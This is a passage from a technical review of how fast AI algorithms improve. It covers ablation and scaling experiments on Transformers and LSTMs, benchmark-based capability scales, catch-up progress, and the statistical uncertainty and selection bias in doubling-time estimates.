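The 42% is only approximate, even before any allowance for sampling error. If the doubling time were 8.4 months, the gain from algorithms would be about 7,400-fold and its log share 39%. If it were 6.1 months, the gain would be about 210,000-fold and the share 47%. The million-fold growth in physical compute is also a round number. Ho and colleagues say compute doubled roughly every six months, which gives 260,000-fold growth over nine years. With that figure and the original 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, the log share would be 44%.

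## Experiments that add or remove one innovation at a time

The fitted trends for language models show how fast algorithms improved, but not which innovations were responsible. To find out, researchers train models that differ in only one innovation and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. They can replace one part of a modern system with its older version (an ablation) or add one new part to an old system. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes shows whether the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

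Adding an innovation to an old system measures its value without the other innovations, while removing it from a modern system measures its value when the others are already present. The two results can differ, for the same reason that shares can depend on order.

### Small gains from newer components

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and measured the compute that version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

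| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the network's internal signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with the AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the non-linear function inside the network | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
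| A different learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

The combined gain from these innovations is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer needed only 1.33 times less compute than the Retro version. When they included the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the measured gain was 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7.

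They suspect that an old part works worse among modern parts than it did in its original setting. If so, multiplying the results of separate ablations would overstate total progress. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7.

### Gains that grow with scale

For their scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, as the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 operations upwards:

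loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

The exponent α, which measures how fast the loss falls as compute C increases, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the modern Transformer's exponent is higher than the LSTM's, its compute advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

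Even the figure of 29 probably involves some extrapolation. The largest LSTM's training run used about 10^17 operations by the usual 6ND rule, and the fitted curve gives a loss of about 4.8 at that amount of compute.

The choice of optimiser barely changed the exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues also treat the newer Transformer components as scale-invariant. That is reasonable within the range they tested, but if the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 persisted, the gain from those components would nearly double as compute grew a millionfold.

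Their other scale-dependent innovation is a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10^19 operations, a factor of 1.8 at 10^21 and about 18 at 10^24. They don't know which recipe many developers used, so they can't tell from this calculation how much the new advice contributed in practice.

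### From an eightfold gain to 3,360-fold

At small scale, all the changes tested give a combined measured gain of 7.9-fold. Adding rough literature estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and tokenisers raises this to about 76-fold, which is 290 times less than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore extrapolate their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations. They take this 2023 compute budget from the general trend among notable models, which rises less steeply than the compute of the top model at each date.

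| Step | Gain at the 2023 scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | Extrapolated from small models, with a calculated adjustment for the proportions |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's proportions | 3.7 | Calculated from a published scaling law |
| Newer Transformer components together | About 1.3 | Measured on small models and assumed constant |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | Taken from the literature |

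These factors multiply to about 3,360, allowing for rounding. The two scale-dependent steps account for 88% of the total on a log scale, and the move to Kaplan-style Transformers alone accounts for 72%. The total leaves out data and tokenisers because their estimates are very uncertain. Including them at their full values of 3 and 1.68 would raise the total to about 17,000.

This doesn't confirm the 22,000 figure, because the extrapolation is too sensitive to the fitted exponents. Their statistical error is tiny, but nobody has spent years learning to scale LSTMs as they have with Transformers. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, up or down, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Tuning that raised the LSTM exponent from 0.067 to about 0.074 would be enough to produce the lower figure.

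The total also depends on which method gets the 2023 budget. According to the published coefficients, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Retro Transformer with that budget, close to the 1,300 implied by the first two rows of the table. If the LSTM has the 2023 budget, the Transformer can match it with about 1/230 of the compute, and the total falls from 3,360 to around 600. The 3,360 figure is therefore closer to Christiano's new-hardware test than to his old-hardware test.

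### Adding innovations to a small GPT-2

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They added several of each to nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, and trained every version for 50,000 steps. They calculated each gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the modified version needed to match the original's final loss. If a modified version never matched it, they compared the two at the modified version's best loss.

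| Addition | Model with about 50 million parameters | Model with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The top three are the supposedly compute-independent innovations, and together they produce the study's headline gain of up to 3.5-fold. But their combined gain falls by almost half in the larger model, so the experiment is weak evidence that they are compute-independent. The study tested only two model sizes, and trained both for far fewer steps than usual, which is too little to tell whether the decline would continue.

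In the table, the three innovations together yield slightly less than the product of their separate gains, which is 3.65 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger one. This contradicts Sanderson and colleagues' suggestion that the innovations reinforce one another. The shortfall is much smaller than in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, perhaps because Sanderson and colleagues added innovations to an old system rather than removing them from a new one.

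Multi-query and sparse attention both simplify the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Their reported gains rise with model size, as the theory predicts, but remain below 1. For sparse attention, the reported gain in the larger model contradicts the losses. Its best loss was 3.418, lower than the original's 3.542, so its gain should be above 1 by the study's definition. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, which would be stronger evidence of scale dependence than the published gain.

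Counting operations does not capture the time saved by FlashAttention, which rearranges the same calculation to move less data around the chip. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore close to 1, even though it cut training time for the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

The study's largest figures come from the literature rather than these experiments. They include gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, based on translation systems, and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts. The estimate of 11 comes from comparing the processor hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which also differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed other comparisons and put the gain from mixture of experts at no more than 2.

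*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI by one of the study's co-authors, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent innovations. Multiplying the study's literature estimates gives these innovations a log share of only 86% to 89%. That is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, but partly by coincidence, since they count mixture of experts as scale-invariant.

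### Identical algorithms, different rates

The same innovation can produce different estimates of algorithmic progress in fields that train models at different scales. Suppose two fields both replace LSTMs with modern Transformers over ten years, and by the end one trains its models with 10^18 operations and the other with 10^24. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, extended far beyond the models they tested, give an effective-compute gain of about 90 times in the first field and 19,000 times in the second. Algorithms would appear to double effective compute every 18 months in the first and every eight months in the second. If physical compute grew a thousandfold in both, algorithms would account for 40% of the total gain in the first and 59% in the second, measured on a log scale.

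This may explain part of the difference between image classification and language modelling. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving comes from training runs of roughly 10^16 to 10^17 operations. At a similarly small scale, Gundlach and colleagues measured an eightfold gain for language, which rises to 76-fold when estimates from the literature are included, so vision does not look slow by comparison. The 22,000-fold figure for language applies to much larger models, and no comparable experiment shows how the vision saving would change at that scale.

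Scale dependence may be stronger in some domains than in others. Hippke's tests of two Stockfish versions found nearly the same compute saving at both levels of play. Josephson calls for experiments in vision and biology, which would show whether scale dependence is unusually strong in language.

A gain credited to algorithms may also depend on more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms brought only about a 20-fold gain for a training budget of 10^16 operations, compared with a 3,360-fold gain at the 2023 scale. On a log scale, 63% of the larger gain is available only with the larger budget. That part requires both the new algorithms and the added compute, but a yearly trend attributes all of it to algorithms if it arrives steadily.

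### Methods developed for growing compute

Forecasters often assume that capability = A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Since they can't observe A, they divide capability by T to calculate it, much as economists treat growth that labour and capital don't explain as higher productivity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that Gundlach and colleagues' results show this model to be misspecified. They offer an extreme alternative:

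capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 does not increase capability until T also rises. When T reaches 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000, and the usual calculation shows a tenfold improvement in algorithms at that point, although the improvement happened earlier. In this model, permanently freezing compute would eventually stop progress, however good the algorithms became.

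The evidence against the usual model depends mainly on one change of architecture in small models, so Cunningham and colleagues go too far in calling it conclusive. But they also give a reason why past progress might lead us to overestimate how much algorithms need growing compute. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. With fixed compute, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might have searched instead for better ways to use small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this effect of resources on research "directed technical change".

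Researchers also disagree about how small an experiment can be and still reveal a method that helps at large scale. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" run at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains. Forethought says that scale dependence can support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

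There is some evidence that algorithms can improve quickly without ever more compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They cite Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale estimate as only 1.5-fold a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because training time also reflects faster code and possibly faster chips, and GPT-2 was much larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Counting the operations in those training runs would show how much of the 700-fold speedup came from using less compute.

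## One capability scale built from many benchmarks

The language-model estimates above mostly rely on prediction loss. Benchmarks of reasoning, coding or general knowledge are closer to what people use the models for, but each usually distinguishes leading models for only a year or two before their scores cluster near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale and uses it to measure algorithmic progress.

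### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the questions are about equally hard, because scores then climb from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

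The next table applies the formula to three of the paper's capability estimates and three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4.

| Invented benchmark | GPT-4 (C = 1.60) | GPT-4.5 (C = 2.09) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 0.5) | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Middling (D = 2) | 17% | 59% | 93% |
| Hard (D = 3.5) | 0.05% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

Only the benchmark of medium difficulty separates the three models clearly. On the easy one, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ by less than 0.2 points, which a few lucky answers could produce. Ho and colleagues fit the formula to raw scores by least squares, so a small difference near 0 or 100% has little effect on the estimates. Converting the scores to log-odds first would have magnified such differences.

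The curve still has problems at both ends. Its formula doesn't account for random guessing, which scores about 25% on a four-option test, or for faulty questions, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%. When few models have done well on a new benchmark, most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the data about as well as the S-curve, so we can't tell from the data which shape is right.

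Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, B's results link the two benchmarks and put A and C on the same scale. The dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, they fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

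On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Leaving out benchmarks at random made little difference to this rate, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. *Messier* (2026) fits a similar scale to results on individual tasks. Its ranking of 74 models is close to that of Epoch AI's updated version of the index, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the distances between models, which estimates of algorithmic progress depend on.

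### From capability to compute

To convert capability into compute, Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Stretching the capability scale multiplies Δb and k equally, so its arbitrary unit doesn't affect this factor.

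Estimating k requires models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. Ho and colleagues found three such families, all generations of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. They used this value to calculate b for other models. Among non-distilled frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

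| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly compute saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The full range is therefore 1-fold to 50-fold. A low k raises the estimate in two ways, because it attributes more of the rise in capability to algorithms and makes each unit of capability equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

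Using more models doesn't resolve the uncertainty. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure raised it to 0.22 and lowered the saving to 2.7-fold a year. That slope is probably too high, for the same reason as the chess slope in Thompson and colleagues' regression. Adding release date as a variable raised the saving to 20-fold a year, but date and compute are probably closely correlated here too.

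Ho and colleagues also made two direct checks that don't require an estimate of k. In the first, they grouped models of similar capability and tracked how the least compute used in each group fell over time. It fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year across ten overlapping groups, with a median of about 10. Each group is 0.3 units wide, which at the average k is equivalent to a sixfold difference in compute, so two models in one group can be a year of progress apart.

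The second check held training compute roughly fixed and measured how fast capability rose. Across 19 levels of compute, the gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. At the average k, the median corresponds to an 11-fold saving, close to the first check, but the lowest and highest gains correspond to savings of 1.8-fold and about 14,000-fold. Ho and colleagues consider both checks less reliable than their main estimate.

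### Progress that changes the slope

The sixfold figure assumes that better algorithms raise b but don't change k. If they raise k instead, the line gets steeper and the compute saving varies with the amount of compute used.

For example, suppose a year of progress adds the same 0.297 units at 10^25 operations, but does so by making the line steeper while leaving capability at 10^21 operations unchanged. The old algorithms would then need 2.4 times as much compute to match a new model trained with 10^23 operations, 5.9 times at 10^25 and 14 times at 10^27.

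The available data are too sparse to show how much of this happens. LLaMA 3.1, the newest of the three families, has the lowest k, the opposite of what a steepening line would produce. In the fixed-compute check, the yearly gain was 1.6 units near 10^23 operations, 0.3 near 10^24 and 1.2 above 10^26, with no steady trend. But each LLaMA slope is based on only four models, and the results above 10^26 on only three. The small-scale ablations remain better evidence that slopes can change.

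### Catching up with a model that already exists

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. The estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability after a model first reaches it. It affects how soon smaller developers can match a leading model, whereas frontier progress affects how far the leaders can advance.

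The study covers models from 2023 to 2025, with capability scores from the company Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in training compute a year. Averaging the slopes on a log scale with subjective weights gives about 60-fold. These two figures differ partly because some slopes are extreme, including one that Epoch AI reports as 30,000-fold a year. MIRI forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

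The main difference from the sixfold estimate is which models set the trend. Ho and colleagues' main estimate follows models that set records for capability, while MIRI's follows models that set records for low compute. A developer racing to be first may use compute wastefully, and later developers can distil its model into smaller ones. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't by itself advance the frontier of capability.

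Mertens and colleagues show how much the choice of models matters within one dataset. Shared algorithmic progress reduced compute requirements 7.5-fold. Over the same period, the compute of the smallest model to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Those declines average 6-fold and 63-fold a year over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025.

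Some of that fall could occur without any progress. Among models from the main developers, Mertens and colleagues find a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for developer and release period. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a log scale, the best of 100 such models would on average be about four times as efficient as the best of 10. As developers release more models, the lowest recorded compute keeps falling even if the typical model doesn't improve. Errors in the compute estimates have the same effect, because the method picks out models whose compute was underestimated.

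Three other objections concern the scores themselves, and they also apply to the sixfold estimate. Developers may train newer models specifically for popular benchmarks. Test questions may leak into the training data (contamination), and older questions have had more time to leak. Finally, reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, which uses compute that the training total doesn't include.

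Ho and colleagues tested for the first problem by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with those on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large. If the gap were real and had built up over two years, removing it would lower the sixfold rate to about fourfold. The test is weak, though, because publishing a score on a benchmark isn't the same as training for that benchmark.

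Compute used at answer time could matter more. Epoch AI reports that its index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Learning to reason at length is an algorithmic improvement, and developers have probably put less effort into non-reasoning models since then. But if an old model needs ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model that uses 100 times as much compute per answer, the tenfold saving applies only to training compute.

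### The same progress in other units

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the benchmark scale with METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The time horizon is easier to interpret, while the benchmark scale can include many more kinds of test. Ho and colleagues found that the two are closely related, with each unit of capability multiplying the time horizon by about 40. By that relation, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the time horizon by 48, but it raises scores on the three invented benchmarks by 1, 76 and 3 percentage points.

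*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with one whose budget stays fixed but who benefits from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. The gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with an upper limit, because both approach the limit, but it keeps growing on an unbounded measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, like the capability scale.

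In an illustration based on METR's data, two developers follow the same trend at different speeds. The gap between their time horizons widens, while the gap between their success rates on four-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks eventually closes. The curves aren't forecasts, but they show that a narrowing gap in benchmark scores doesn't prove that cheap models are catching up in every useful sense.

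Their theorem applies to gaps in performance, not to compute savings at a fixed score, which are the same whatever units performance is measured in. The sixfold estimate is less secure than a measured saving because it also assumes that capability rises linearly with log compute. After a non-linear rescaling of capability, the relationship would no longer be linear, and a single k couldn't describe it.

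### Why the scale can't yet join domains

Placing SAT solvers and protein structure predictors on this scale would require systems with scores in more than one domain. A SAT solver has no score on a general-knowledge test, and a structure predictor can't solve logical formulas. Without systems that link the domains, the solvers' capabilities and their benchmarks' difficulties could all be shifted or stretched, with the slopes adjusted to match, and the predicted scores would stay the same. The fitting program would still return numbers because it includes a small penalty on large values, which selects one of the equally good solutions. That penalty would then determine the position of solvers relative to language models.

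Testing a language model on logical formulas and chess positions as well as text benchmarks would help show how hard those tasks are for language models, but a dedicated solver still wouldn't have a general capability to compare. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one number may describe language models fairly well because they all learn by predicting internet text, but this reason doesn't apply to solvers.

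Even within one field, models may not have been tested on the same benchmarks. *vla-eval* (2026) counts more than 509 robot-control models, of which 81% have results on only one benchmark and 6% on three or more. Ho and colleagues' requirement that each model have results on at least four benchmarks would exclude nearly all of them. For language models, by contrast, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) could link older and newer tests using ten widely reported benchmarks as anchors.

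The method is better suited to comparing subjects within language modelling, where the same systems are tested in each subject. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering with 167, although Astra led on the combined index. These scores don't separate the effects of algorithms and compute, but Mertens and colleagues' regressions do. In those regressions, shared algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 11 on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro.

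*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also finds faster progress in mathematics. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. Gains at fixed compute may therefore be concentrated in a few subjects, and a single capability number would average out that difference.

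## How uncertain the estimates are and whether domains differ

The published doubling times are close, at about nine months for vision and eight months for language. But both estimates are so uncertain that one field could be improving three times as fast as the other.

### The published intervals

Erdil and Besiroglu measure this uncertainty by resampling, as do Ho and colleagues. Each group draws models at random from its dataset, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then refits the formula and repeats the process. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The language figures below all come from the March 2024 version of Ho and colleagues' study.

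| Estimate | Central (months) | 95% interval (months) | Yearly gain implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 8.95 | 3.55 to 25.4 | 1.4- to 10-fold |
| Language, main fit | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 1.8- to 6.3-fold |
| Language, ten best-fitting formulas together | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 1.6- to 256-fold |
| Language, allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 | 1.8- to 18-fold |
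| Language, counting repeated passes over the data, known cases only | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 | 1.5- to 380-fold |
| Language, the same, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 | 1.6- to 5.7-fold |
| Language, non-transformers only | 8.8 | −30.6 to 34.8 | Not defined |

The interval for the ten formulas is wider than the one for the main fit because it also includes doubt about which formula is right, so it better reflects the overall uncertainty for language.

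The two rows on repeated passes show how much the estimated doubling time depends on which models are included. Leaving out about 90 models with an unknown number of passes gives 3.5 months, while keeping them and assuming a single pass gives 9.1 months.

The ends of the intervals are also rough. Ho and colleagues used 100 resamples for the main fit, so each end depends on two or three extreme results. Erdil and Besiroglu report that algorithms expand effective compute by 24.6% to 215% a year, which converts to doubling times of 3.9 to 34 months rather than 3.55 to 25.4. Using different random resamples for the two ranges would explain the mismatch. In 2% to 5% of resamples, depending on the formula, their fitting procedure produced very different coefficients that matched the data about equally well.

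### Negative doubling times and skewed ratios

A negative doubling time means that algorithms got worse. At −30.6 months, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss doubles every 30.6 months instead of halving. Algorithms for non-transformer language models probably didn't get worse. With only 127 of these models, the data are too noisy to give a reliable trend, so some resamples show a decline by chance.

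The interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months is easy to misread because the doubling time in years is ln 2 / g, where g is the yearly growth rate of effective compute. As g falls towards zero, the doubling time rises without limit, and when g drops just below zero, it becomes a huge negative number. No progress therefore corresponds to an infinite doubling time, which lies outside the interval, even though a doubling time of one day lies inside it. Growth rates are easier to interpret. The ends of the interval correspond to rates of −0.27 and 0.24 a year, and zero lies between them, so the non-transformer data are consistent with no progress.

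The main language fit is more certain, but not completely. The sum of its yearly coefficients for parameters and data is positive in 95.2% of 1,000 resamples and negative in the rest. Effective compute can still grow in some of the negative cases because the two coefficients have different exponents.

Even when every resample shows progress, dividing one noisy coefficient by another produces a lopsided interval. The vision fit's doubling time of 8.1 months comes from dividing the compute coefficient of 0.154 by the yearly coefficient of 0.159, which has a standard error of 0.045. The doubling time would be 5.1 months if the true yearly coefficient were two standard errors higher, and 18.6 months if it were two standard errors lower. This range does not account for error in the compute coefficient.

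This skew also affects the central estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu report the mean of their resamples, which a few very long doubling times raise, while Ho and colleagues report the median. The median for vision is probably nearer eight months, so the small gap between the two fields may come entirely from the choice of average.

### Testing vision against language

Because doubling times are skewed, it is better to compare their logarithms, which are roughly symmetric here. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the published intervals give approximate standard errors:

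- **Vision:** (ln 25.40 − ln 3.55) / 3.92 = 0.50
- **Language:** (ln 14.3 − ln 4.5) / 3.92 = 0.29
- **The difference between them:** √(0.50² + 0.29²) = 0.58

The observed difference is ln(8.95 / 8.4), or 0.06. Dividing it by its standard error gives a z-score of 0.1, far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the newer language estimate of 6.1 months and the same standard errors, z is still only about 0.7.

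The 95% interval for the ratio of the two doubling times runs from 0.34 to 3.3. The central estimates would have to differ about threefold to reach significance, so the lack of a significant difference isn't evidence that the rates are equal. Using the interval from the ten language formulas widens the ratio's range to between 0.24 and 5.5.

If physical compute doubles every six months, as Ho and colleagues assume, the main language interval also implies a wide range for algorithms' log share, from 30% to 57%.

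Progress looks slower in linear programming than in language modelling. A ninefold software speedup in about 20 years is a doubling every 76 months, which is well outside even the widest interval for language-model doubling times whose ends are both positive. The comparison is less clear for mixed-integer programming. The 50-fold speedup on problems that both generations of solvers finished implies a doubling every 43 months, but the lower bound of 335-fold for the whole benchmark implies a doubling time of at most 29 months, and possibly much less.

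### Chess, Go and protein structure

Thompson and colleagues report variance shares rather than doubling times, so they need a different test. In a regression on one variable, R² is the square of the correlation r. Estimates of r near 1 are skewed because r can't exceed 1. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale:

w = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the observations are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, w has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of observations. Converting the ends of the interval for w back to r and squaring them gives an interval for R².

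| Regression | n | R² | r | w | Standard error of w | 95% interval for R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo | 31 | 0.88 | 0.938 | 1.72 | 0.19 | 0.76 to 0.94 |
| Go, Elo | 104 | 0.49 | 0.700 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.34 to 0.62 |
| Chess, logged Elo | 31 | 0.80 | 0.894 | 1.44 | 0.19 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| Go, logged Elo | 104 | 0.63 | 0.794 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Protein structure, GDT_TS | 5 | 0.87 | 0.933 | 1.68 | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.99 |

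On the ordinary Elo scale, the two games differ by 0.85 in w. The standard error of that difference is √(1/28 + 1/101), or 0.21, so z is about 4.0. If the two games had the same true correlation, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

With logged ratings, the difference shrinks to 0.36 and z falls to about 1.7, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Manso's thesis gives a higher R² of 0.77 for logged Go ratings, which lowers z to about 0.4. Whether chess and Go differ significantly therefore depends on the scale used for playing strength.

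The data from the five protein systems are compatible with an R² anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. Even fields with more data can be hard to tell apart. Three-day weather forecasts have an R² of 0.94 from 22 observations, but comparing them with chess on the Elo scale gives a z of only 1.2.

The true intervals are wider than these because the observations aren't independent. Chess programs often build on earlier versions or borrow ideas from each other, so two related programs provide less information than two unrelated ones. Ho and colleagues found a similar problem in language modelling, where the errors of models from the same paper had a correlation of about 0.45. If three game programs provided only as much information as one independent program, z for the difference between chess and Go on the Elo scale would fall from 4.0 to about 2.1. If four programs provided only that much, z would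 be 1.7 and the difference would no longer be significant.

Even a significant difference in R² wouldn't show that computing power has a different effect in the two games. The fitted slopes are 242 and 246 Elo points, with standard errors of about 17 and 25, so they differ by 4 points with a standard error of 30. The standard errors of the slopes are calculated from R² and the number of observations.

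### Time and compute rise together

Ho and colleagues warn that algorithms improved at the same time as training runs grew, so their fit suffers from the same collinearity as a regression on computing power and the year. A simplified version of the language fit, with data as the only input, shows why this collinearity affects the doubling time so much.

Suppose the logarithm of the loss falls by M each year. Part of the fall, a, comes from better algorithms. The rest is b × g, where b is the exponent for data and g is the yearly growth rate of datasets. The rate of algorithmic progress is then

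a / b = M / b − g

Researchers can measure M and g fairly well from the overall trends, but a small error in b has a large effect. The March 2024 coefficients are 0.036 for a and 0.040 for b. If we assume, for illustration, that datasets grow fourfold a year, M is about 0.091. The next table varies b and holds M and g fixed.

| Exponent b | Rate of algorithmic progress a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
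| 0.03 | 1.66 | 5 months |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 9 months |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 19 months |
| 0.06 | 0.14 | 5 years |

All four exponents lie within the published 95% interval for b, 0.023 to 0.062. The doubling time in the full fit is less uncertain than b, because the fit also includes parameters and errors in the two yearly coefficients tend to offset each other.

The overall trend can't show which value of b is right. The best evidence comes from comparing models released at about the same time but trained on different amounts of data. This comparison is fair only if the models trained on more data have algorithms as good as the others' on average.

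### Laboratories choose their compute

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this condition probably fails. A laboratory can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use, so the decision may depend on how good the algorithms are. The language fit can't account for this because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year.

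If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, so the estimate of the exponent b is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If those laboratories use less data, the errors usually go the other way. Whitfill gives a plausible argument for each case. Firms that are good at collecting data may also be good at designing algorithms, but a firm that can release the leading model with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a larger one.

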